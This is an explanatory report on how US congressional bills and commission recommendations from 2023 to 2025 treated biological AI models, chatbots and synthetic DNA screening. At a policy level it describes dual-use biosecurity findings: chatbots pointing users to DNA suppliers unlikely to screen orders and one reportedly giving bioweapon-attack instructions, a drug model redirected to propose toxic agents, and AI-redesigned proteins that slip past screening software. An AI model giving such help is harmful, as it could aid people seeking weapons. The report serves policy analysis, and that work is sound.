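# Biological AI models in US congressional bills and commission recommendations, 2023 to 2025

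## What are biological design tools, and how could a law tell them from chatbots?

Between 2023 and 2025, members of the US Congress introduced bills on AI and biological weapons, public health preparedness, and the sale of synthetic DNA. During the same period, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary advisory body that Congress had created, and several other panels made recommendations on the same risks. By December 2026, none of the bills had become a law that places enforceable duties on developers, suppliers or users. The subject belongs to biosecurity, the effort to prevent the deliberate misuse of biological agents, knowledge or equipment.

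Biological design tools and chatbots differ in their inputs and outputs, who can use them and who makes them, so a rule that Congress writes for one can easily miss the other.

### Two kinds of model

A large language model is an AI model that is trained mainly on text and answers in ordinary language. People usually use one through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They type a question and read the reply, which requires no special training.

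A biological design tool is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, that predicts or proposes biological molecules. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which takes a chain of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and predicts the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into. Its developers trained it on several hundred thousand structures that laboratories had determined experimentally over decades, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Another tool, RFdiffusion, generates new proteins. Using these tools requires some knowledge of biology and computer science, and the NSCEB staff paper *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) described them as out of reach for untrained users.

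*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, June 2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" and argued that these tools and chatbots add to the danger in different ways. Chatbots mainly widen access to existing knowledge. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but, on one hypothesis, did not understand the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot could fill that kind of gap. The evidence at the time was slight. Sandbrink cited a one-hour exercise in which chatbots helped students with no scientific background identify potential pandemic pathogens and possible ways of obtaining them, but the exercise had no comparison group using internet search instead.

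Biological design tools mainly extend what experts can do. Some biologists think natural pathogens trade off how easily they spread against how much harm they do, and Sandbrink worried that a skilled group with good enough tools might escape that trade-off. The tools might also make agents' effects more predictable, which could make such weapons more appealing to governments. The United States never put the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s into its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. On Sandbrink's account, chatbots would give existing capabilities to more people, design tools would give greater capabilities to a few, and the two together would give those greater capabilities to many. Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative, and said design tools might one day also lower barriers to misuse if their designs came to work without laboratory testing.

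How far design tools have raised that ceiling is still in dispute. In 2025 the National Academies concluded that existing tools could design simple molecules, including toxins, but could not design a self-replicating virus from scratch, because too little data links viral sequences to traits such as transmissibility. That December, Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a House subcommittee that researchers had built viable bacteriophages from complete genomes generated by an AI model. Bacteriophages infect bacteria, so the result falls well short of a human pathogen, but it makes the Academies' more general statement about viruses out of date.

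Chatbots that operate design tools make the two kinds of model harder to tell apart. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on a protein design task. Seven refused outright, but the best of the others could select the right tools and use them about as well as human specialists on the steps where the study compared them. In early 2024 the need for expertise looked like a settled difference between design tools and chatbots, but these results make it a poor basis for a legal definition.

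The difference in who makes the models has lasted better. When Sandbrink wrote, only a few companies could afford to train the largest language models, while both universities and companies often released design tools as open-source software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The analysts who made the count classed some of the tools as potentially dangerous, and 61.5% of those were fully open-source. A legal duty on developers of leading chatbots would fall on a few large firms with legal departments, but a duty on all developers of design tools would also fall on university laboratories. Many design tool developers are probably beyond the reach of US law.

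### Why DNA suppliers appear in AI bills

A design tool produces data, in the form of a string of letters or a set of coordinates. The data can't harm anyone until somebody makes the molecule. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, says that somebody would have to synthesize an AI-generated design and then evaluate it before anyone could know whether it had any practical use or posed the risk that the model predicted.

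The usual first step is gene synthesis, making physical DNA or RNA from a digital sequence. (The federal texts of 2026 call it nucleic acid synthesis.) A researcher orders the DNA from a company or makes it in-house on a benchtop synthesizer. If the aim is a protein, the researcher then puts the DNA into cells, which produce the protein, and tests whether it behaves as the model predicted. Often it does not, and the cycle starts again. The National Academies described this physical work as a bottleneck that better AI models do not remove, although they expected automated laboratories to ease it in time.

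That makes the DNA order a natural place for a check. Sandbrink called it the boundary between the digital and the physical and recommended mandatory synthesis screening, in which a supplier checks the ordered sequence and the customer's identity before shipping. Leading suppliers were already doing this voluntarily and wanted a legal minimum for the whole industry. Screening works the same way whether the idea for the order came from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook, so legislators would not need to decide which AI models are dangerous. But screeners look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that official guidance or rules treat as possibly contributing to harm, and they find them largely by resemblance to known ones. They could therefore miss a sequence from a design tool that works like a known one but looks different.

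### Five ways to write the distinction into law

A legal text can distinguish biological design tools from chatbots by naming the tools or by specifying the models' training data, capabilities or intended use. Or it can use one general definition of AI that covers both.

The wording of a statute's definitions matters more since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the courts' long practice of deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, explains that Congress now has to get its definitions right in the statute itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that companies that cannot tell whether a rule covers them may do more than the law requires out of caution, or less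 by mistake.

A bill could simply use the words "biological design tool", which would make clear that its drafters had more than chatbots in mind. They would still need to define the term using one of the other approaches, because the vocabulary is unsettled. Sandbrink's original term covered tools that help to design proteins or other agents, but excluded other biological software. Pannu speaks of "biological AI models", a wider class that includes models of whole cells. The Congressional Research Service writes of AI used "in conjunction with" biological design tools, as if the tools were separate from AI.

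*Executive Order 14110* defined biological models by their training data. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). It told the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large AI models and set a much lower size threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Developers know what data they used, so they can apply this test before the model is finished. But the wording arguably excludes three-dimensional protein structures, which are biological data but may not be sequence data. It also excludes a chatbot trained on a large biological collection and far more text, because that data is not "primarily" biological. The type of data also doesn't show how dangerous a model is, since a model trained on crop genes would count as well.

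A definition based on capability comes closer to the worry. The same executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One example it gave was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design or acquire biological weapons, which is almost word for word Sandbrink's concern about chatbots. His concern about design tools, that they make experts more capable, does not appear among the examples. The definition also required that a model be trained on "broad data" and be useful across a wide range of contexts, and a specialized protein model would probably meet neither requirement. A capability test can therefore target one kind of model without naming either. But someone has to measure the capability, and Pannu told Congress that experts had no comprehensive shared understanding of which capabilities of biological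 models matter most or how to test for them.

The clearest example of a definition by intended use is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024. Among models above a compute threshold (a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training), the bill would have covered "broadly capable", general-purpose models and models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", chemistry and certain other fields. These categories correspond quite well to chatbots and design tools. But "relating to biology" is very broad, and people can use a model for purposes its developer did not intend. In Pannu's example, a model that can design a harmless virus to carry gene therapy could also help to design a more dangerous one.

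The remaining approach is to define only AI in general. Adams and colleagues found that federal bills have tended to reuse one or both of two existing definitions. The older, from the defence authorization act for 2019, includes any artificial system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". The other, from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. Both definitions cover AlphaFold and ChatGPT. Such broad wording remains usable as technology changes, but it doesn't distinguish biological design tools from chatbots. An agency ordered to study "AI" and biological weapons could comply by studying only chatbots.

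Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, objected to general definitions on these grounds. The word AI covers both systems that write text and systems that predict protein structures, and their risks have little in common. A law that applies to "AI" will therefore cover many systems that need no regulation, and courts will struggle to determine its limits. Schuett recommended that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and then define the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause it. The objection is strongest against laws that impose duties, since an overly broad definition does less harm in a bill that only commissions a study.

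A text may combine several of these approaches, as the executive order did. The definition determines only which models are covered, not who must do anything about them. For example, a bill can define design tools carefully but require only that an agency write a report.

### How a bill becomes law

Most bills stop early in the legislative process. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber's officers refer it to the committee responsible for its subject, and the committee's chair decides whether it gets any attention, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The committee may hold a hearing, but to send the bill on it must hold a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely choose which reported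 bills reach a vote. In the Senate, a single objection can force supporters to find 60 votes out of 100 to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text, which the President then signs or vetoes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. All this must happen within the two-year Congress in which the bill was introduced. Unfinished bills from the 118th Congress lapsed in January 2025, and those from the 119th will lapse in January 2027. Sponsors who doubt that a small bill can pass alone often try to attach it to one that Congress is expected to pass, such as the annual defence authorization.

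Congress has created more than 170 commissions since 1989, usually to study a problem and report back. Their recommendations are "only advisory", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). They take effect only if Congress or the executive branch later acts on them, and in most cases Congress does not have to respond. Five times, however, Congress set up a commission to choose military bases for closure and arranged in advance to handle the list under a fast-track procedure, so that members could not rescue the bases in their own districts one at a time.

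## What did the bills on AI and public health preparedness require?

In July 2023, Senators Edward Markey (D-MA) and Ted Budd (R-NC), both members of the Senate health committee, introduced two bills on the danger that AI might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. One would have required the Department of Health and Human Services to assess the risk, and the other would have required it to produce a strategy. Neither bill would have placed any duty on the people who build, sell or use AI models.

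### The risk assessment bill

The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (S. 2399) consists of one main sentence and two optional items. It would have added a paragraph to the law that sets out the duties of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. This official heads the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the part of the health department that plans for public health emergencies. Both the official and the agency are called ASPR.

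Federal law already requires ASPR to work with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Director of National Intelligence and others to "maintain a current assessment of national security threats" that could cause a public health emergency. S. 2399 would have expanded that duty by requiring ASPR to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" on whether people could use advances in AI to develop "novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons". The requirement covered both intentional and unintentional use, so it would have included laboratory accidents.

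S. 2399 doesn't define AI. It gives two examples, "open-source artificial intelligence models and large language models", after the words "such as", so ASPR could have looked at other models too. Because "open-source" describes only how a developer releases a model, large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the only specific kind of model the bill names.

ASPR's initiatives "may include" monitoring biological risks that could cause sudden, extraordinary loss of life and lasting damage to governments and economies, whether or not those risks involve AI. They may also include putting a summary of the risk assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, the health department's periodic plan for public health emergencies.

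The word "may" made the summary optional for ASPR, but several descriptions of the bill missed this. A press release from Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, said that ASPR would "report to Congress". The law firm Akin Gump, in *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), said that ASPR would issue a report. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the summary as a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's official summary of the bill is more accurate, and mentions the National Health Security Strategy only as an example of what ASPR might do.

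If ASPR had chosen to include the summary in the National Health Security Strategy, Congress would have received it, because the health secretary must submit the strategy to congressional committees. The U.S. Code calls for a new strategy every four years starting in 2018, so Congress might have waited until 2026, when the next one after the bill's introduction was due. S. 2399 set no deadline for the assessment itself.

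Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 4704, on 18 July 2023. That number appears in the bill-tracking service LegiScan's entry for the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) and in Kuiken's Congressional Research Service report, *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (2023). Akin Gump mistakenly gives the number as H.R. 4702, which is one of the gene synthesis bills from the same week. Kuiken quotes the same main sentence for the House and Senate versions.

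The Senate sent S. 2399 to its health committee. The House bill reached the Health Subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee on 21 July 2023, and LegiScan lists no action on it after that. Eshoo was the subcommittee's senior Democrat, but her party was in the minority and did not control the agenda. Both bills lapsed in January 2025, when the 118th Congress ended and Eshoo retired.

### The strategy bill

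Budd led the second bill, the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (S. 2346, 2023). It would have required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to send Congress, within 180 days of enactment, a strategy for dealing with misuse of AI that threatens "national health security". The Secretary would have had to consult with people who understand AI and with developers of medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines against biological attacks and epidemics.

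Most of the strategy's required contents were standard for a preparedness plan and not specific to AI. The strategy had to include an overall framework, the Secretary's duties and goals, and metrics for judging success. It also had to identify where public health capabilities fell short of those goals and explain how to close the gaps.

The last item is more specific to AI. The strategy had to include ways to mitigate two risks from the misuse of AI: the development of biological weapons and "the design of viruses and bacteria that are resistant to treatment". The Secretary could add other risks.

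This list is narrower than the publicity for the bill suggested. Budd's office described the strategy as dealing with "biological or chemical weapons", but the text does not mention chemical weapons. It also doesn't mention pathogens that spread more easily or that escape a vaccine (which is arguably different from resisting treatment). The strategy would have had to cover such pathogens only if they were biological weapons or if the Secretary chose to add them. Since the bill is about "misuse", it probably leaves out the accidents that S. 2399 covered.

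A final clause would have added to ASPR's permanent duties. ASPR already coordinates policy on federal responses to public health emergencies, and the law extends this to responses under the national plan for cybersecurity incidents. S. 2346 would have added responses under the AI strategy to the same provision in similar words. However, the bill provided no money and didn't require anyone to update the strategy as AI changed.

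S. 2346 also lapsed with the 118th Congress. Budd and Markey reintroduced it as S. 501 on 10 February 2025, this time without a companion bill on risk assessment. Only the bill number, the date and the number of the Congress differ from the 2023 text. In the nineteen months between the two versions, President Biden had signed an executive order with a separate reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, and President Trump had rescinded the order. The sponsors did not borrow the order's wording to mention such models. S. 501 went to the same Senate committee as S. 2346 and had not become law by December 2026.

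### Would either bill have covered a protein design model?

Suppose a university laboratory trains a protein design model like RFdiffusion and puts it online for anyone to download. Suppose also that a skilled user could misuse it to redesign a toxin, or to alter a viral protein so that an existing drug no longer works.

S. 2399 would have covered this model, mainly because the laboratory released it as open source, which matches one of the bill's two examples. If the laboratory had kept the model on its own servers and let researchers use it through a website, it would have matched neither. ASPR would then have had to rely on the general phrase "technical advancements in artificial intelligence", which the bill did not define. The missing definition probably matters less than it seems, because few people would deny that a protein design model is AI.

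The larger problem is that ASPR could have complied without examining the model. It had to determine whether people could use AI to develop pathogens or weapons. It could have based its answer on tests of one open-source chatbot and one commercial chatbot, which would have covered both of the bill's examples. Those results would have shown how much chatbots help a novice, but very little about what a design tool lets an expert do. Even if ASPR had wanted to examine protein models, it would have struggled to choose the tests, given the lack of expert agreement that Pannu described.

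S. 501 covers the model more clearly. It uses the broad definition of AI from the 2019 defence authorization act, which covers protein models whether or not their developers release them openly. The bill's second listed risk also describes a design task, so officials planning for AI-designed viruses that resist treatment would have found it hard to ignore design tools, although they could have considered only chatbots that explain published research on drug resistance.

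S. 501 required a public health plan, which could address the consequences of misuse without anyone studying the AI models. For example, the Secretary might have proposed stockpiling a wider range of drugs and detecting outbreaks faster, which would be sensible whatever tool an attacker had used. Of the two bills, only S. 2399 required an assessment of AI itself, and its examples pointed officials toward chatbots.

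If both bills had passed in 2023, ASPR's assessment could have informed the Secretary's strategy, but neither bill required this. The timing also made it unlikely, because the strategy was due within 180 days and the assessment had no deadline. Neither bill would have required the laboratory to do anything or given officials the power to demand its model, data or test results.

### What prompted the bills

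The sponsors cited evidence about both kinds of model. The 2023 release from Budd's office pointed to two studies, and the first was about design. Kuiken describes how a company called Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took its AI model for drug development, which normally penalized predicted toxicity, and made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' thresholds. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical warfare agents, and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. The company did not try to make any of the new ones. (The release dates this study to 2019, but Kuiken cites it as a 2022 paper.)

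The study shows how easily someone can turn a design model to a harmful purpose. But the model designed small chemical compounds, so the study is only indirect evidence about viruses and bacteria, which are far more complicated.

The second study, which Sandbrink also cited, was the student exercise with chatbots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Kuiken, the chatbots also named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders, and suggested that people without the necessary skills hire a contract laboratory. Budd's office said the exercise had found that chatbots can help people without laboratory training "to develop viruses". That overstates the finding, because the students obtained information but the exercise did not test whether they could use it.

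In October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Eshoo, the House sponsor of H.R. 4704, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office about AI and biosecurity. Eshoo warned that people could easily redirect drug discovery models to design lethal molecules, according to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP*. Eshoo compared this with an earlier complaint about Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator whose developers had released it without adequate safeguards. That history may explain why the bill mentions open-source models. When introducing the bill, Eshoo said that AI could be used to "design new, lethal biological agents" or to bring back some of the worst pathogens in history, in a statement that Vote Smart reproduces. Oddly, the bill's examples leave out design models, which were Eshoo's first concern.

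Markey came to the subject partly through chatbots and other generative AI. In June 2023 he and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, for a detailed assessment of the harms of generative AI. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023) presented the new bills as a response to warnings that AI could let malicious people design weapons "with limited technical knowledge". That description combines the two dangers, since it has novices doing what design tools then mostly helped experts do.

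The sponsors' release for S. 501, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), cited the same two studies and repeated the wrong date. Its only new example was a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek had provided instructions for a bioweapon attack.

The Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for Progress, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security endorsed S. 2399, according to Markey's office. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists praised it for identifying risks before they arrived from unexpected directions. At least one of the four organizations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thought that the kind of model mattered. Its account of a talk on AI and the life sciences described biological design tools separately and reported the speaker's view that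 different AI models need different oversight. The speaker's example was a tool that helps design vaccine candidates and might also find variants of a pathogen that escape the vaccine.

### What witnesses and analysts added

A week after the senators announced their bills, the AI company Anthropic warned a Senate hearing about biological risks from AI. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave the year's fullest testimony on the subject on 8 November 2023, before a health subcommittee that Markey chaired. His written testimony, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2023), named large language models and biological design tools as separate sources of risk, a distinction S. 2399 had not made. Its examples of design tools included models that design viral vectors or predict how a pathogen might evade the immune system.

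Inglesby asked Congress to concentrate on two possible outcomes: AI making it easier to recreate dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and AI helping someone create an entirely new agent that could start a pandemic. In earlier work on biological threats, Inglesby had seen officials neglect the most extreme risks, and feared they would do so again. Neither bill required officials to rank risks by severity, although S. 2399 allowed ASPR to monitor catastrophic ones.

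One of Inglesby's proposals resembled S. 2399. Congress would commission a rapid report on whether President Biden's executive order, then nine days old, adequately addressed the most serious biological risks or whether new legislation was needed. Inglesby suggested that ASPR write it. The order already required several studies of AI and biological threats, but it did not require agencies to send them to Congress or to recommend laws. The proposed report would have had a clearer purpose than the assessment in S. 2399, which did not have to lead to any recommendation.

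The other proposals went well beyond the bills. Inglesby wanted the health department to be able to require every buyer of synthetic DNA to use a supplier that screens orders and customers. Developers of models with serious biological risks would have to test them for dangerous capabilities. A federal agency would audit the models and advise Congress on what powers it needed if a model failed, such as the power to pause development. Inglesby pointed out that the executive order required companies to report the results of such tests but not to run them, and that nobody can recall an open-source model after its release.

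Inglesby also wanted the testing requirement to apply to "all entities (not just companies)". The executive order's reporting rule for the largest models applied only to companies. Inglesby thought this was probably because universities were not building models of that size at the time. But universities build many design tools, so a testing requirement limited to companies would have left universities out even if it covered the kinds of models they build.

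The main doubts were about how dangerous AI-generated designs were. Kuiken, whose report described the bills without taking a position, cautioned that designing a new molecule or DNA sequence with AI does not mean that anyone can produce it. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that some people had played down what AI could currently do in biology. These doubts are a reason for caution about restrictions, but a weak objection to S. 2399, which was meant to find out how large the risk was.

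A stronger objection is that ASPR did not need the bill, because it already had a legal duty to keep its threat assessment up to date and could have included AI on its own. On this view, S. 2399 would have required ASPR to do part of its existing job, without extra money or a deadline. The best reply is that an agency with a long list of threats may neglect a new one until Congress names it in law, as it has with cybersecurity.

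Neither bill would have limited a model's training data or capabilities. The bills therefore avoided one danger Kuiken raised, that such limits could make biological design tools less useful for legitimate research.

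## How did the gene synthesis bills deal with sequences designed by AI?

Markey, Budd and Eshoo sponsored bills on synthetic DNA in the same week of July 2023 that they introduced their AI bills. Markey and Eshoo proposed making screening compulsory, while Budd and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed improving the government's voluntary guidance. Neither proposal mentions AI. Both cover physical DNA and RNA and the machines that make them, so the drafters did not have to distinguish chatbots from design tools.

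But the bills could only have helped against AI-designed sequences if suppliers recognized the dangerous ones, which depended on how they screened.

### Why a list can miss a new sequence

Under the "best match" rule in federal guidance, a supplier searches a database for the known sequence that most closely resembles an order, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If that sequence belongs to a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists, the order generally counts as a sequence of concern, and the supplier looks into the customer before shipping.

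Comparing orders with known sequences works well when someone orders part of a known virus. It works less well for a redesigned protein, because a protein's function depends largely on its folded shape, and very different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes. A design tool can look for a chain that keeps the shape but changes much of the sequence. The closest match to the new DNA may then be a harmless gene, or there may be no close match. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) recounts research showing that AI design tools can produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening software misses, and that updated software can catch most of them.

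Suppliers could flag more distant matches, but they would then stop more harmless orders. Broad definitions have caused difficulty before. In 2004, for example, Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, and defined the virus to include any virus with at least 85% of its gene sequence. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, this definition arguably covered vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious crime.

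The alternative is to judge a sequence by what it does instead of where it comes from. As early as 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that experts explore such a "function-based" approach to regulating dangerous agents, as Epstein and colleagues describe. It also found that scientists did not agree on how to define the sequences associated with those agents, or on how best to screen for them.

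To compare the bills, suppose a start-up with no federal funding uses a design tool to create a protein that acts like a regulated toxin but only distantly resembles it, then orders the DNA from an American supplier.

### The Securing Gene Synthesis Act

Eshoo introduced the House version of the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act*, H.R. 4702, on 18 July 2023, and Markey introduced the Senate version, S. 2400, the next day. The two texts are almost identical. They would have amended section 351A of the Public Health Service Act, under which the health department regulates listed pathogens and toxins.

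The Secretary of Health and Human Services would first have assessed the costs and benefits of different ways to detect misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA, and identified those with benefits "larger than their costs". The Secretary would then have required suppliers and makers of synthesis equipment to screen, checked that they did, and charged fees to pay for enforcement. Federal agencies and recipients of federal funds could have bought only from suppliers and equipment makers that the department had at least provisionally verified.

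The bill defined a supplier broadly, including anyone who makes DNA for delivery to a customer in the United States, so foreign companies would have had to screen their American orders. The definition also covered an organization that makes DNA for someone else within it, such as a university with a facility that serves its own laboratories. The Secretary could have exempted whole classes of supplier after weighing the costs and benefits. The bill set no deadline for the regulations, only one of 1 January 2026 for a report to Congress on how federal research agencies were complying.

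The penalty clause seems to contain a mistake. It would have let the government withhold or revoke the research funding of any entity that violated "subsection (b)(2)(E)", which is the provision on fees. The drafters probably meant (F), the purchasing rule, since loss of research funding is a natural penalty for a laboratory that buys from an unverified supplier. They might also have meant (C), the screening requirement. The House version cites the same provision. Suppliers might still have faced punishment, because section 351A already provides civil fines for breaking the regulations made under it.

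The bill would have covered the start-up's order despite the lack of federal funding, because the duty to screen applied to the supplier. It is less clear whether the supplier would have noticed anything. The bill used the term "misuse", which is broad enough to cover a newly designed toxin, but left the detection method to the health department. The order would probably have gone through if the department had only required suppliers to compare sequences with listed agents, but might have been stopped if they also had to predict what a sequence does.

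A supplier could have challenged the broader rule in court by arguing that the department had no power to require screening for anything other than listed agents. The existing provision is about preventing criminals from gaining access to those agents, and the bill would have added screening as one way of doing that. The department could have replied that the new text refers to misuse of synthetic products generally.

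The bill also defined the minimum length of DNA it covered as the shortest length that allows "an unambiguous analysis of such product's potential misuse". This makes some sense for a fragment of a known virus, since a longer fragment is easier to identify, but there may be no length at which the analysis becomes unambiguous for a protein that nobody has seen before.

The bill also did not explicitly require suppliers to check their customers, though the department could have included customer checks in its screening rules. These checks would have been particularly useful for sequences designed by AI, because a supplier that can't tell what a sequence does can still ask who wants it and why.

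### The Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act

Hickenlooper and Budd's *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023), S. 2356, would have given the health department one year to update its screening guidance for DNA suppliers. The senators said in their summary that the department had not updated the guidance since 2010 and had no central database of sequences of concern. The bill provides only for recommendations, and suppliers that ignored them would have faced no penalty. Franz nevertheless describes the bill as establishing "screening requirements".

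The recommendations had to cover checks on customers, screening software, record-keeping and safeguards built into synthesis equipment. The department also had to maintain a list of sequences of concern, invite the public to suggest additions, and review the list regularly with other agencies and outside experts. The department would have surveyed the industry to find out what products and machines existed, and helped companies that asked.

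S. 2356 has the better wording for AI-designed sequences. Suppliers were to screen for sequences that the Secretary determines "may contribute to toxicity, pathogenicity, or virulence", which roughly means the ability to poison, to cause disease, and to make the disease severe. Because this wording describes effects, it applies equally to natural genes and to new ones produced by a design tool. The 2010 guidance was much narrower. According to ASPR, it recommended screening for stretches of at least 200 base pairs unique to regulated agents.

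The wording would have helped less in practice than it seems to. The Secretary had to determine which sequences might contribute to harm and put them on a list, but officials can't list an individual sequence before anyone knows it exists. The bill allowed them to deal with this by describing whole families of proteins or recommending software that predicts function, but it didn't require them to do either. "May contribute" is also very broad, because many genes that help a pathogen cause disease are harmless on their own.

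The health department adopted much of this change without the bill. In October 2023 it issued revised guidance that defines sequences of concern to include all sequences that contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity, whether or not they come from a regulated agent. In its Federal Register notice, the department acknowledged that the regulated agents did not represent all the risks and that "novel types" of sequences might also pose risks. The guidance was still voluntary. The Senate's 2023 package to renew the main law on public health emergencies included S. 2356, as Franz notes, but Congress did not enact the provision.

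Under S. 2356, the start-up's order would have matched the description of what suppliers should look for. A careful supplier with good software might have flagged it, or become suspicious when checking the customer, but a supplier that did not screen could have shipped the DNA legally.

### The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act

A third proposal, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, would have assigned work on the quality of screening to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate industry.

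The first version of the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, H.R. 9194, dates from 30 July 2024. The House Science Committee approved it that September, according to Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker (2024), but it lapsed with the 118th Congress. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 3029, on 28 April 2025. The committee approved it by voice vote the next day, according to the legislative database Open States (2025). The House passed it on 20 July 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee a day later, according to the tracker BillTrack50. It got further than any other synthesis bill but had not become law by December 2026.

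H.R. 3029 would have NIST study how to make screening more accurate and reliable, keep databases of dangerous sequences secure, and check whether a supplier's system works. NIST would also convene companies, universities, non-profit organizations and customers to agree on best practices. That group's findings would go to Congress within 18 months of its first meeting. The version that passed the House authorizes $5 million a year for 2027 to 2031, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

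The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act is the only synthesis proposal from 2023 to 2025 that mentions AI. Under the bill, NIST would develop best practices for managing the risks of engineering biology, "including risks associated with the use of artificial intelligence". The bill does not define AI or distinguish design tools from chatbots. The reference to AI appears outside the part on DNA screening, so NIST could test screening software without trying it on AI-designed sequences. Salinas did refer to "the development of AI systems to design nucleic acid sequences" during the House debate, according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026).

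The bill would not directly affect the start-up's order. The supplier might eventually have better software and a reliable way to test it, but could decline to use either. Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, presented this as an advantage. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* describes the standards as voluntary and the bill as avoiding "new federal mandates". If a later law made screening compulsory, it would need some way to measure whether a supplier's screening was good enough, and the standards could provide one.

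### The 2026 bills

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3741, combined a mandate with technical standards. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules and require it to review them at least every two years.

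The rules would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that synthesize it (including benchtop synthesizers), to people in the United States. These suppliers would have to screen orders against a government list of sequences of concern and verify their customers' identities and that they have a legitimate purpose. They would also need a confidential way to share information about suspicious orders, so that someone could notice a customer buying pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies. Recipients of federal funds could buy only from suppliers that comply.

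The bill provides for much stricter enforcement than its predecessors. Auditors would check suppliers' records of how they screened orders and customers, and would run adversarial tests at random intervals, in which someone might pose as a customer and try to buy a dangerous sequence. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to correct the problem before losing its approved status. The Attorney General could sue suppliers that break the screening rules, and courts could order them to stop or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organization.

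The text that Cotton's office released also has a faulty cross-reference. It allows lawsuits against suppliers that do not comply within the grace period in "subsection (a)(5)(C)", but that subsection does not exist, and the grace period is in (a)(5)(B). The mistake matters less than the one in S. 2400, because the Attorney General could still sue over a breach of the screening rules themselves.

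S. 3741 refers to the growing "ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences" and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". This wording covers AI-designed sequences without defining AI, and would also cover sequences that a person designed without it. Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) reports that the lawmakers behind the bill cited concerns about genes designed by AI.

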